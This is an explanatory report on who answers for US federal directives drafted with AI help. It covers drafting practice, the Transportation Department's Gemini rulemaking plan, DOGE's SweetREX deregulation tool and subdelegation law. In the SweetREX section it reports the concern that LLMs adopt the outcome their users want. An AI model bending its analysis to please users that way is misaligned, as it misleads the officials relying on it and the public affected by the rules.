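# Accountability for government directives drafted with AI assistance

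## What a government directive is and who writes it

A government directive is an official text that tells officials or the public what to do. In the United States federal government, directives range from the President's executive orders to a letter telling one university that its grant is over. The signatory is the official in whose name a directive goes out. The drafter, who writes the words, is often somebody else, such as a staff lawyer, a contractor, or occasionally a lobbyist. Federal agencies have recently started drafting with large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that generate text in response to written instructions called prompts. When a directive turns out to be unlawful or mistaken, somebody has to answer for it, and American law was dealing with directives drafted by one person and signed by another long before software could write them.

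### The main kinds of directive

The kinds differ mostly in who issues them and in where their legal force comes from.

An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the executive branch. No statute defines the term, as White (2018) notes in *Executive Orders as Lawful Limits on Agency Policymaking Discretion*. No statute or clause of the Constitution gives the President a general power to issue such orders either. According to Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide written for Congress, the power is considered inherent in the office. An order is therefore binding only if a statute or the Constitution authorizes what it commands. In 1952 President Truman's Executive Order 10340 told the secretary of commerce to seize and run privately owned steel mills. The Supreme Court struck it down because the justices found no authority for it in an act of Congress or the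 Constitution.

A proclamation usually addresses the public. Many are ceremonial, but some have legal force because Congress has let the President activate a law by proclamation. The *Cato Handbook on Executive Orders and Presidential Directives* gives the example of Proclamation 9844, in which President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border in February 2019. Well over a hundred statutes give the President extra powers once he has declared an emergency.

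A presidential memorandum goes to one agency head or to all of them. Andrew Rudalevige, a political scientist at Bowdoin College, writes in a guide for Good Authority (2025) that the textbook difference is that the President uses his own power in an executive order, while in a memorandum he tells an agency to use its power. On January 20, 2025, for example, a Trump memorandum ordered every department to deliver "emergency price relief" to Americans, which the departments could attempt only under statutes they already administered. Presidents often ignore the distinction, and it matters little in law because the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose opinions bind the executive branch, concluded in 2000 that a presidential directive's effect depends on its substance, not its label.

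Agencies issue regulations, or rules, on subjects over which Congress has given them power. A rule issued through the required procedure has the same force as a statute. The Environmental Protection Agency's limits on pollution from coal-fired power plants are regulations.

Guidance is an agency's statement of how it interprets the law or plans to use its discretion, and it is not supposed to bind the public by itself. Whether a policy can be issued as guidance or must be a regulation can be disputed. Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, the 2012 program that shielded some immigrants brought to the country as children, began as a memo from the secretary of homeland security on the use of enforcement discretion. (Good Authority points out that Google's AI-generated search summary attributed it to an executive order by President Obama.) In 2021 a federal judge in Texas held that the program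 should have gone through the full procedure for regulations.

An individual decision letter applies a statute, a regulation or the terms of a grant to one person or organization. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship, sent such letters to grantees, telling them it was ending their grants.

### The Administrative Procedure Act

Most of the law on agency directives is based on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. For most regulations, the act requires an agency to publish a proposal, take written public comments, and publish the final rule with an explanation. Guidance is exempt. The act also lets people sue over agency action that harms them, and directs courts to set aside action that is arbitrary, skips a required procedure, or exceeds the agency's legal authority (ultra vires). Through this review, courts have developed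 a duty to give reasons, which requires an agency to defend its action with the reasoning it relied on at the time. The law professor Bridget Dooling bases her case against AI ghostwriting on that duty.

The Supreme Court held in 1992 and again in 1994 that the APA does not bind the President, so people who object to an executive order usually sue the officials who carry it out. White also points to *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2012), in which the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency carrying out a lawful presidential order through a regulation need not answer public comments that attack the policy the President chose. The reasons the public is owed can therefore depend a good deal on whether a choice first appears in an order or in a rule.

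### Who wrote directives before AI

Presidents rarely write their own executive orders. The best evidence is Rudalevige's book *By Executive Order* (2021). He drew a random sample of 544 orders from the nearly 5,850 that presidents issued between 1937 and 2004, and traced how each proposal took shape using the files of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. He scored the orders by origin, and Benn (2024) reuses the scores and explains the scale in *Unilateral Action Reconsidered*. An order scores 0 if cabinet departments produced it, 1 if its origins were mixed but departments did more of the work, 2 if they were mixed but the President's central staff did more, and 3 if it came predominantly from the central staff.

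Around six in ten orders were mainly the work of departments and agencies. Between 44 and 49 percent came almost entirely from agencies outside the Executive Office of the President, according to *The Role of Federal Agencies in Presidential Administration*, a review on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s Notice & Comment blog. The median order took 33 days to produce, and the slowest took 1,646. Rudalevige also found 237 drafts that no president issued, most often because of opposition within the bureaucracy (37 percent of cases).

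The drafts follow a procedure that Rudalevige (2020) traces in *Central Clearance as Presidential Management*. Under a 1962 order from President Kennedy, whoever wants an executive order sends OMB a draft with an explanation of its purpose and effect. OMB's lawyers edit it and circulate it to every agency with an interest, and OLC checks its form and legality. OMB's director then sends the President a package with a memorandum asking for his signature. The law professor Tara Leigh Grove, who interviewed White House officials from four administrations, likewise found that presidents seldom take part before a final draft is ready to sign.

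The sample behind these figures stops in 2004, and OMB's files are a poor guide to orders that bypassed OMB. According to another post on Notice & Comment, officials of the White House Domestic Policy Council drafted the first travel ban of 2017, and it apparently never reached OMB, though OLC cleared it. Rudalevige (2026), in *Swept Away*, counts 217 executive orders in the second Trump administration's first ten months, against an average of 46 a year over the previous five decades. Bloomberg Law's *‘Welcome to the Thunderdome’* (2025) reports that Stephen Miller, now a deputy chief of staff, and a group of loyalists began devising such actions soon after leaving office in 2021, and that the team worked out the details in West Palm Beach before the inauguration. The agency share for 2025 may well be far below six in ten, but people other than the signatory still did the drafting.

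Regulations are longer and more technical, and career staff do much of the writing. *Inside Agency Statutory Interpretation*, a survey of rule drafters at nine departments and agencies, drew responses from 128 officials whose main duties included interpreting statutes and making rules. Contractors also do some of the writing. In *Regulatory Body Shops*, Dooling and Potter (2024) distinguish contractors who do clerical work, contractors who supply specific expertise, and "regulatory body shops", whose employees work inside an agency like its staff. One agency employee told them that contractors did everything right "up to pushing the big red policymaking button."

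Nobody knows how much rulemaking contractors do. Brookings' *How much of rulemaking is done by contractors?* found that agencies spent an average of $26 million a year on contracts for regulatory analysis between 2001 and 2021, and another $13 million on cost-benefit studies. Rachel Potter, who wrote it, thinks this is probably only a small part of the total, since agencies can book the same work under vaguer headings and don't have to disclose which parts of a rule a contractor produced. The largest firm in her data, Tetra Tech, earned nearly all of its $152 million from the Environmental Protection Agency while also advertising help to companies that must comply with the agency's water rules.

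Lobbyists' role in drafting directives is the hardest to trace. In October 2024, Dumain and Cama reported in *Documents show oil and gas industry plans for Trump* that a trade association of drilling companies had plans that included three draft executive orders for Trump to sign if he won. The leaked documents gave the orders' titles but not their texts, so they cannot show how much of the wording, if any, a president later signed. The practice is old, at least for bills. In 1954, President Eisenhower's budget director complained that the Agriculture Department was letting outside interests draft the President's farm legislation.

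### Deciding, drafting, reviewing and signing

Producing a directive involves four distinct roles: deciding what the government will do; drafting the text; reviewing the draft for policy, law, or accuracy; and signing it.

One person can do all four. An agency head might decide on a grant, then type, reread and sign the letter herself. For many early executive orders, two people divided the work. A cabinet member sent the President a written recommendation, and the President wrote "Approved" or "Let it be done" on it. The modern clearance procedure spreads the roles over dozens of people in several agencies, which makes it hard to tell where the decision was made. The decision is formally the President's, but an agency may have proposed the order and other agencies narrowed it weeks before he saw it.

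Officials sometimes want a directive signed before they have decided what it should say. In December 1980 a Carter aide sent OMB a draft order that the President's domestic policy adviser, Stuart Eizenstat, wanted signed as soon as possible. An OMB lawyer replied that it did not read like an executive order. The aide said Eizenstat still wanted one, and the lawyer told him to "dream up something to put in it."

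Federal law already separates deciding from drafting when agencies use contractors. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, explains the rule in *Contractors in Rulemaking* (2022). "Determining" the content of a regulation is an inherently governmental function, which only federal employees may perform. Helping to develop a regulation, which can include writing its first draft, is only "closely associated" with such a function, so an agency may hire a contractor to do it if the agency supervises the work more closely than usual. Potter doubts that this distinction works well in practice, because a person who chooses the words of a rule is often choosing some of the policy. She and Dooling suggest that Congress or OMB could reserve the drafting of rules for agency staff, as OMB already does for the drafting of legislation.

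Benn's results give some support to the worry that drafters shape substance. She scored 420 of Rudalevige's orders for how much latitude they left the agencies carrying them out. Orders written in the agencies left less latitude, the opposite of what her theory predicted. An order produced by departments had roughly a 65 percent chance of leaving minimal latitude, against about 30 percent for one from the President's central staff. The pattern held after controlling for the order's importance and policy area. This is still a correlation, and agencies may simply draft the narrower orders, but it would be odd if the drafter's identity made no difference to the text.

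### Degrees of AI involvement

An AI system can do more or less of this work, so "drafted with AI" can mean very different things. Most cases fall into one of five levels of AI involvement.

| Level | What the AI system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research | Finds statutes and earlier orders, summarizes public comments | Decide, write, review and sign |
| 2. Editing | Shortens, corrects or rephrases text that staff wrote | Decide and write, then accept or reject the changes |
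| 3. First draft | Produces a text from a prompt | Decide beforehand, then check and substantially rewrite the text |
| 4. Whole text, light review | Produces the text that goes out | Decide in outline, read the text quickly, change little, sign |
| 5. Choice of the action | Selects what to do, such as which rule to repeal or which grant to end | Approve the selection or pass it along |

The levels do not always build on one another. If an official let a system choose which grants to end but wrote every letter by hand, the directive would be at level 5 with no AI drafting. A long regulation might also have one section at level 4 and the rest at level 1.

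Under the contractor rule, levels 1 to 3 seem to pose less difficulty, because they resemble work that agencies have bought from outside firms for decades. At level 5 the system does something close to "determining," which a contractor may not do. Level 4 is harder to classify, because the official has settled the general direction, but the system wrote the text, including any policy contained in the wording, and nobody examined it closely. Officials can truthfully say at levels 3, 4 and 5 that there was a "human in the loop," meaning that a person reviewed or approved the output before it took effect, but the phrase doesn't specify how much that person did.

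When Truman's steel order reached the Supreme Court, the case depended on what power the President had, not on who had written the order. Other disputes depend on whose name is on the directive, or on whether the stated reasons were the real ones. Four different people can now decide on, draft, review and sign a directive, or software can fill one of those roles. Which of these roles carries legal responsibility?

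## How agencies use AI to draft rules and orders

Federal agencies have used AI for years to translate documents, analyze data and sort public comments, but using it for drafting is newer. The two best-documented cases are a Department of Transportation plan to write rules with Gemini, Google's LLM, and a program called SweetREX, built to pick out regulations to repeal and write the documents repealing them. SweetREX was built by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that President Trump created in January 2025. Most of what outsiders know about either case comes from leaks, anonymous interviews and records requests.

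### The Transportation Department and Gemini

Jesse Coburn of ProPublica reported the department's plan in January 2026, drawing on internal records and interviews with six staff members. The month before, more than 100 employees, including division heads, senior attorneys and rule writers, had watched a demonstration of the department's version of Gemini. The presenter asked the audience for a possible subject for a notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency describes a planned rule and invites comments. He typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice. One staff member recalled that it lacked the binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. Gemini had presumably written only the preamble, where an agency explains and defends its rule.

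According to attendees, the presenter thought Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. One remembered him calling most of what goes into a preamble "word salad." He didn't seem worried about hallucinations, the false statements and nonexistent sources that LLMs sometimes produce, because staff would catch them. One employee concluded that the job would become proofreading.

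At a meeting in January, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said that Gemini should produce a draft rule in no more than 20 minutes. He said the department should be able to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, ready for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews important rules before publication. Writing and revising a complex regulation can otherwise take months or years. According to the meeting notes, Zerzan said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone," and did not want perfect rules or even very good ones.

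An 80 to 90 percent share could be level 3 or level 4 of AI involvement, depending on whether staff rewrite the draft or only proofread it. Zerzan's remarks at a meeting suggest that staff only proofread, but the remarks are not a written procedure.

Staff who objected said that rulemaking requires knowledge of the subject and of existing statutes, regulations and case law, and that a mistake in a transportation rule could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department also has fewer people to check the drafts. By January 2026 it had lost almost 4,000 of its 57,000 employees under the second Trump administration, including more than 100 attorneys.

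Jordan Ascher of Governing for Impact, an administrative law group, goes further in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026), arguing that the department means to let LLMs decide policy as well as draft rules. The evidence for LLMs deciding policy is weaker. Ascher relies partly on an official's prediction that humans will end up monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions," but the official was speaking on a panel about AI adoption across the department, not about rules. The meeting notes show that Zerzan wanted speed and volume, but they don't show who would choose the policy.

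Nobody outside the department can say how far the plan has progressed. A staff member briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule, which was unpublished at the time. Between July and September 2026, the FAA proposed rules on emergency medical kits, medical standards for people with diabetes, and flights near an airport named after President Trump. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists their titles, dates and comment deadlines, but not how they were drafted. The AI-drafted rule could be among them, or it could still be unpublished.

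There is also reason to discount some of the department's enthusiasm. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica they knew of no plan to use AI for rulemaking elsewhere. Two of them doubted the claim, and one called it "very much a marketing thing." In July 2026, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported mounting concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

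### DOGE's deregulation plan and SweetREX

DOGE proposed a larger plan in a slide presentation dated July 1, 2025, which the Washington Post obtained. DOGE would run about 200,000 federal regulations through an AI tool, and it estimated that the government could drop about 100,000 of them because no statute required them. The deadline for cutting half of all regulations was January 20, 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. The presentation was meant to persuade agencies, and the figures in it are DOGE's own. According to Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*, which summarizes the Post's story, DOGE also wrote that it had used the tool in more than 1,000 regulatory assessments at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and for "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

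The tool took the name SweetREX from Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate and economics undergraduate who created it, and it runs mainly on Gemini. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the slides and staff instructions that DOGE gave to HUD, including the reviewer guide *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026). The slides lay out five steps:

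1. The software analyzes every regulation a program office is responsible for and recommends keeping, deleting or partly deleting each section. Program staff review the recommendations, and the result is a first "delete plan."
2. The software produces Word documents with the deletions marked. Staff settle the plan and recommend a procedure, either a notice of proposed rulemaking or a direct final rule, which skips the usual proposal stage and is meant for changes nobody is likely to contest.
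3. The software drafts the notices and direct final rules. Attorneys review and rewrite them, then send them to OIRA.
4. Once the public has commented, the software groups similar comments and writes responses. Staff review these and draft the final rule, and attorneys prepare the version for submission.
5. The software drafts updates to the department's earlier notifications, and staff and attorneys check them.

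The slides are inconsistent about step 4. In another set, the software also writes the final rule. A user picks the public arguments the rule should take into account, asks for a draft and receives it by email "within a few minutes." The attorneys then edit it.

Reviewers make most of their judgments in a spreadsheet with one row for each section of the regulations. Each row shows whether the software found that a statute requires the section, and reviewers choose "agree," "disagree" or "exclude." DOGE told them that the "proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case." To accept a deletion, a reviewer selects "agree" and has almost nothing more to do. To keep a section that the software proposed deleting, the reviewer has to write three or four sentences on why the agency's mission, its statutory duties or the integrity of its programs depend on it. Deleting a section that the software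 recommended keeping takes only one sentence. The software then uses these explanations when it drafts the rule. DOGE estimated that the work on one section takes 1.2 hours with AI and 30 without.

The recommendations come from a prompt of more than 8,000 words and nine criteria. DOGE said it derived the criteria from Executive Order 14219, Trump's February 2025 order on deregulation, and from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the 2024 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Four are legal, such as whether the regulation has a clear basis in the best reading of its statute. Three are policy judgments: whether its costs appear to outweigh the public benefits, whether it holds back innovation or economic development, and whether it puts undue burdens on small businesses. The last two concern redundant text and distinctions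 based on race. All nine are reasons to delete something, and what a regulation achieves is considered only when weighed against its costs.

The model's inputs matter as much as the criteria. The inputs listed on DOGE's slide are the statutes that a regulation cites as its authority, copied from the House of Representatives' online edition of the U.S. Code. The slide lists no data on costs or benefits, though DOGE promised a fuller economic analysis later. Until then, the model would have had to judge costs and benefits mostly from what it learned in training. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem point out in *FAR from the APA* (Notice & Comment) that the government probably does not know in detail what that training consisted of, because it buys commercial models on commercial terms.

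In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, people who described the documents raised two further objections. One said that LLMs tend to adopt the outcome their users want, so a prompt written by people hoping to deregulate will produce more deletions. The other, a former Labor Department employee, thought an LLM could not make reasoned judgments under *Loper Bright* because the decision is vague about how Congress can leave a choice to an agency. The first objection seems stronger here, since the instructions already made deletion the default and the model did not have to guess what DOGE wanted.

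SweetREX is the clearest federal example of level 5, in which software selects the action. DOGE says repeatedly in its slides that agency teams make all the decisions, which is formally true.

It is not known whether any regulation has changed because of SweetREX. Skerry (2026) notes in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, that the tool was still in development in August 2025, when officials discussed it on an OMB video call. FedScoop's sources could not tell from the documents whether HUD had used it to write or rescind any rule, and the Federal Register did not clarify this. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions, and its public list of AI uses omits the tool. Democracy Forward sued four agencies for records in October 2025, and according to Skerry the case was still open in May 2026. By February 2026, Ascher was calling the DOGE service "erstwhile."

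### Treasury and the federal inventory

The Treasury Department has given its lawyers an AI system but has not announced any plan to draft rules with it. Its chief AI officer, Malik (2025), describes in *U.S. Department of the Treasury’s AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* a limited trial of a secure chat system that staff in legal, policy and other offices use. The strategy also covers AI for classifying, extracting and reviewing regulatory and financial documents, but it includes no tool built for writing regulations. An attorney can still ask a general chat system to draft a preamble, so the lack of a dedicated tool probably matters less than it seems.

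The Education Department may be using AI at a later stage, to review and answer public comments. According to Skerry, the National Student Legal Defense Network concluded that the department appeared to have done this, and in October 2025 it sued to find out how much the department uses AI in rulemaking.

Congress requires agencies to list their uses of AI every year. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies in 2025, up from 1,757 the year before. The inventory reveals very little about drafting because OMB lets an agency report certain everyday uses once for the whole organization. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 20 such uses, including "generating first drafts of documents", unlocking phones by face recognition and planning travel routes. An agency has to list a drafting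 use separately only if it counts as "high-impact" or falls outside the everyday list.

The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* lists writing assistance among the Board's common uses of AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *How We Are Using AI* has four entries, all of them general systems for working with text, such as Microsoft's Copilot. The NRC states that AI does not replace professional judgment or legal interpretation. Neither inventory shows whether a particular rule started as AI output. In November 2025, lawyers who follow environmental agencies told Rodriguez (2025), in *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns*, that it was hard to find out why, how and when agencies were using these tools.

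### How good the drafts are

The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, tested AI rule drafting in January 2025, before either of these plans became public. *AI-Generated Regulation* (2025) compared a final rule drafted by a generative AI model with the one the Transportation Department had issued. The model's reasoning was too cursory for an agency rule, and its policy choices followed the number of commenters on each side more than the strength of their evidence. It did better at summarizing comments, which the institute thought could save staff a lot of time and help them avoid missing important ones.

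The finding about numbers is the more interesting one, because an agency is supposed to weigh the arguments in comments on a proposed rule, not count them as votes. One engineer with good data can matter more than thousands of form letters. A drafter swayed by the number of comments would also be easy to manipulate. Skerry describes a case in Southern California, where the regional air pollution authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. Those officials were human, so the weakness isn't unique to software, but an agency that used a model like the one in the test would make it worse.

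The test covered one rule and one model, and the institute expected later models to do better. Its result is now mainly of historical interest. Anyone could repeat the test with a current model, since the proposals, comments and final rules are public. In the Transportation Department's demonstration, the presenter started from a few keywords, with no comments to answer and no finished rule to compare the output with, so the demonstration was not a comparable test.

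### Invented references

Citations to studies that do not exist have embarrassed officials more than any other error. In February 2025 President Trump created a commission under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. to assess chronic disease in children and then propose a strategy. The news site NOTUS checked the references in the commission's first report, "Make America Healthy Again," released in May, and found seven studies that apparently did not exist. An epidemiologist listed as an author of one said she had not written it. The Washington Post then found that some of the links contained a tag that OpenAI's software attaches to citations. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues," and the administration replaced the report with a corrected version.

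The tag is strong evidence that somebody used OpenAI's software on the references, but it isn't evidence about the rest of the text, since a person could have written the argument and then asked a chatbot for sources. The report was not itself a directive, but the commission's strategy was supposed to build on it, so invented studies could have ended up supporting real instructions to agencies.

A 2024 case in Alaska came closer to a directive. The state's education commissioner, Deena Bishop, used generative AI to help draft a policy restricting phones in schools. The Alaska Beacon, a news outlet, found that four of the draft's six citations were to articles that the named journals had never published. Bishop said that this was a first draft and that she had sent the state board of education corrected citations before it met. The version the board voted on still contained some of the errors.

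Other accusations are harder to assess. The student group's complaint against the Education Department, which Skerry quotes, alleges that the Department of Health and Human Services and the Food and Drug Administration have relied on false AI-generated information. The complaint cites news reports for this, so it adds no evidence of its own.

### Presidential orders

People began to suspect that AI had written presidential orders with the first batch of January 2025. Lawyers and legal journalists noticed numbering errors and stilted prose, including a passage in the order renaming the Gulf of Mexico about fisheries "teeming with snapper, shrimp, grouper," and some concluded that a chatbot had drafted the orders. That is possible, but people also misnumber lists and write badly when they hurry, and Trump signed many orders that week. Pasting together sections from several drafts would produce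 the same formatting errors.

In April 2025, the suspicion of AI use extended from the wording of orders to the calculations behind them. For many countries, the tariff rate in one executive order was the US trade deficit with the country divided by US imports from it, then halved. The Verge reported that several chatbots suggested much the same formula when users asked for an easy way to set such tariffs. This too is weak evidence, because an economist or a campaign aide could have come up with such a simple ratio in a few minutes, and chatbots tend to give the simple answer that people would give. If the suspicion were correct, AI would have influenced the choice of tariffs more than the wording of the order.

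Software that claims to detect AI writing does not reliably show whether a directive was drafted with AI. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023. By the company's figures, it had caught only 26 percent of AI-written text and had wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. That month, Ars Technica described a detector that rated the U.S. Constitution as almost certainly written by AI. Many detectors at the time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and legal language is very predictable. Executive orders, for example, open with nearly the same sentence about the authority vested in the President.

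Detectors have improved since then, but orders are still hard to test because several people edit each one and reuse phrases from earlier orders. Even a correct match would show only that a model wrote some of the sentences. It would not show whether the prompt came from a White House lawyer, an agency or an outside group that supplied a draft, or how closely anyone read the result before the President signed it. Establishing that would take a prompt, a file history or a witness. People who doubted the January orders had only the text, whereas ProPublica had witnesses and meeting notes in the Transportation Department case.

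## Subdelegation: who may exercise an official's power

Congress usually gives a power to a named official, such as the Attorney General or the Secretary of Agriculture. These officials can't make every decision themselves, so they pass some of them on. Lawyers call this subdelegation, because Congress has already delegated the power once. An official subdelegates only if somebody else's choice counts as the decision, so a secretary who has her staff research a question and draft an answer, and then decides for herself, has not subdelegated. An official who uses an AI system could be getting help or subdelegating.

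### Subordinates and outsiders

*When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* (Stephenson 2021) gives the example of a statute that requires "the Attorney General" to make a determination but doesn't say who else may make it. Courts presume that she may delegate the determination to her deputy but not to anyone outside the Justice Department. Congress can override either presumption, but must do so clearly.

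Congress sometimes limits which subordinates may exercise an official's power. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the Supreme Court held that Congress had let only the Attorney General, or an assistant attorney general he specially designated, approve applications for wiretaps. The Attorney General's executive assistant was plainly his subordinate but could not give the approval.

The leading case on outsiders is the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004) (*U.S. Telecom*). A 1996 act required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which parts of their networks the established local telephone companies had to share with new competitors. The FCC had to consider whether a competitor would be "impaired" without access to a given part. In 2003 it found that competitors nationwide were impaired without the established companies'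 switches, the equipment that routes calls. But costs varied from market to market, and the D.C. Circuit had already faulted the FCC for ignoring such differences, so the FCC let state regulators reach different conclusions for their own markets.

The states could define a market almost as they liked, and the number of competitors in it could determine whether sharing was still required. A company that objected could ask the FCC for a ruling, but the FCC didn't promise to respond by any particular date, or at all.

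The court held that this was unlawful. The FCC had argued that it could pass on its power because nothing in the act forbade it. Judge Stephen Williams answered that silence doesn't let an agency subdelegate to outsiders. He distinguished outsiders from subordinates because an agency clearly remains responsible when a subordinate decides, but when an outsider decides, the public may not know whom to hold to account. Outsiders may also pursue goals that differ from the agency's and from the statute's, which Williams called "policy drift." The same rule applied even though the outsiders here were state governments and not private companies.

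Williams then listed three ways in which an agency may use outsiders, because in each of them the agency still decides:

- **Conditions.** An agency with broad discretion over permits can require an applicant to get someone else's approval first. The superintendent of the Fire Island seashore in New York, for example, gave driving permits only to people who already had one from the neighboring town.
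- **Facts.** An agency can have outsiders collect information. One federal agency hired a contractor to survey residential treatment centers, and kept the decision on which centers to certify.
- **Advice.** An agency can ask outsiders what it should do, as long as it makes the final decision.

An agency may take advice from outsiders, but it may not "rubber-stamp" their decisions and call them advice. A vague claim that it had the final say does not excuse this.

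Stephenson, who was Williams's clerk when the court decided the case, admires the opinion but thinks it is hard to tell advice from a rubber stamp. He suggests that the FCC's scheme might have survived if the states had made recommendations and the FCC had ruled on each one, even if it had accepted most or all of them. The states could have had almost the same influence, and the only difference would have been an explicit FCC decision that companies could challenge.

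Stephenson also names cases that fit the framework badly. In *Tabor* (1977), the D.C. Circuit let a federal board that certified pension actuaries accept an exam given by private actuarial societies in place of its own. In *Batterton v. Francis* (1977), the Supreme Court let states decide whether fathers out of work because of a strike counted as unemployed for a federal benefit. He thinks the wording of the statutes may explain both results. The telephone act required the FCC itself to consider impairment. In *Batterton*, officials had to determine unemployment "in accordance with standards prescribed by the Secretary," which left more room for others to apply the standards.

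### The President's powers

In 1951, Congress gave the President general permission to subdelegate. Section 301 of title 3 of the U.S. Code (govinfo, *Title 3—The President*) allows the President to delegate a function to the head of a department or agency, or to another executive branch official whose appointment requires the Senate's consent. The President must do so in writing and publish the document in the Federal Register. He can attach conditions and take the power back at any time, and he remains responsible for what the official does with it.

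Much of this delegation is mundane. Under a similar earlier law, President Truman gave the interior secretary a long list of powers in June 1951, including those to appoint members of the National Park Trust Fund Board and to approve regulations on helium.

Under the next section of the code, reproduced in Justia's *Scope of delegation of functions* (2024), the President can't use the general permission to delegate if a law prohibits delegation or names the officials who may receive the power. The limits in section 301 are still less strict than they appear, because the next section preserves whatever inherent right to delegate the President may have and requires no express authorization for an official whom the law already presumes to act on the President's authority.

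Section 301 excludes most of the White House staff. Stephen Miller's post as a deputy chief of staff, for example, does not require Senate confirmation. The President can ask him to draft an order but cannot use section 301 to let him issue one. An AI system, which is not an official at all, does not qualify either.

### Private bodies and agency supervision

*U.S. Telecom* was about what Congress had permitted. The Constitution also limits how much power the government can give to private parties, even with Congress's permission. In *Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. Congress then passed a law under which boards of coal companies only proposed minimum prices, and a federal agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite* (1940).

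The Supreme Court (2025) returned to the subject in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Telecommunications companies must pay into an FCC fund that subsidizes communications services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Every quarter a private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, estimates the companies' revenues and the fund's expenses, and the FCC uses the estimates to set the rate the companies pay. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that the FCC had in effect let a private body set the rate.

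A panel of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in New Orleans, rejected this because it considered the nonprofit wholly subordinate to the FCC, as *The Supreme Court — Leading Cases* (2025), a *Harvard Law Review* survey, recounts. The full Fifth Circuit reheard the case and ruled the other way, reasoning that Congress's broad grant of power to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on a private body were unconstitutional in combination, even if each was lawful alone. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

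Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion relied mainly on the FCC's supervision of the nonprofit. The FCC appoints the nonprofit's board and approves its budget. The nonprofit may not make policy, and if a rule is unclear it has to ask the FCC. Anyone who objects to one of its actions can have the FCC consider the matter afresh. To estimate revenue, the nonprofit only adds up figures that companies submit. Its expense estimates take more work, but the FCC's rules determine who gets a subsidy and how much. The FCC can also revise any estimate before it sets the rate.

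Consumers' Research complained that the FCC approved the estimates almost automatically. Kagan thought this was irrelevant because the recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given." A low rejection rate might mean that the FCC wasn't paying attention, but it might also mean that the FCC and the nonprofit had settled their disagreements informally beforehand, or that the nonprofit's job was so narrow that there was little to disagree about.

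This is hard to reconcile with Williams's warning about rubber stamps, but the two courts were probably answering different questions. Williams asked whether the FCC was still doing the job Congress had given it, while Kagan asked whether a private body was governing. Kagan also found that the FCC did review the estimates, so her remark about approvals went further than the facts required. Still, a government lawyer defending a hastily approved AI draft would quote it.

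### What agency heads give away

Agencies routinely subdelegate. *Subdelegating Powers* (Nou, 2017) mentions more than 376 separate rules under which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had given authority to its staff, and over 500 subdelegations that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once counted. An agency head can let a subordinate decide but keep a veto, or she can give the decision away entirely. In the second case, the subordinate usually also gets signature authority and signs without anyone above checking.

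Nou argues that agency heads give up the veto to motivate specialists. Specialists know more than the agency head, but they will not put much work into a case if they expect her to overrule them, so she commits not to interfere. Nou expects agency heads to do this more when the specialists share their views and when reviewing each decision would take a lot of time.

Her main example is the SEC's power to issue subpoenas. Under Chairman Christopher Cox, enforcement staff had to fly to Washington to present their cases to the commissioners, and several lawyers said this discouraged them. In 2009, under Mary Schapiro, the commission gave the power to its enforcement director, who passed it on to senior staff. The number of formal investigation orders nearly doubled between 2008 and 2012. Some of that increase surely came from the financial crisis and from Schapiro's desire for more enforcement.

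If Nou is right, agency heads have less reason to give final authority to an AI system than to a person. Software does not lose interest when somebody overrules it, so agency heads gain nothing by promising to leave its choices alone. But the time that review takes is a reason to give the system final authority. If Gemini can produce a draft rule in 20 minutes, as the Transportation Department's general counsel wanted, reading the draft becomes most of the work, and skipping it saves most of the time.

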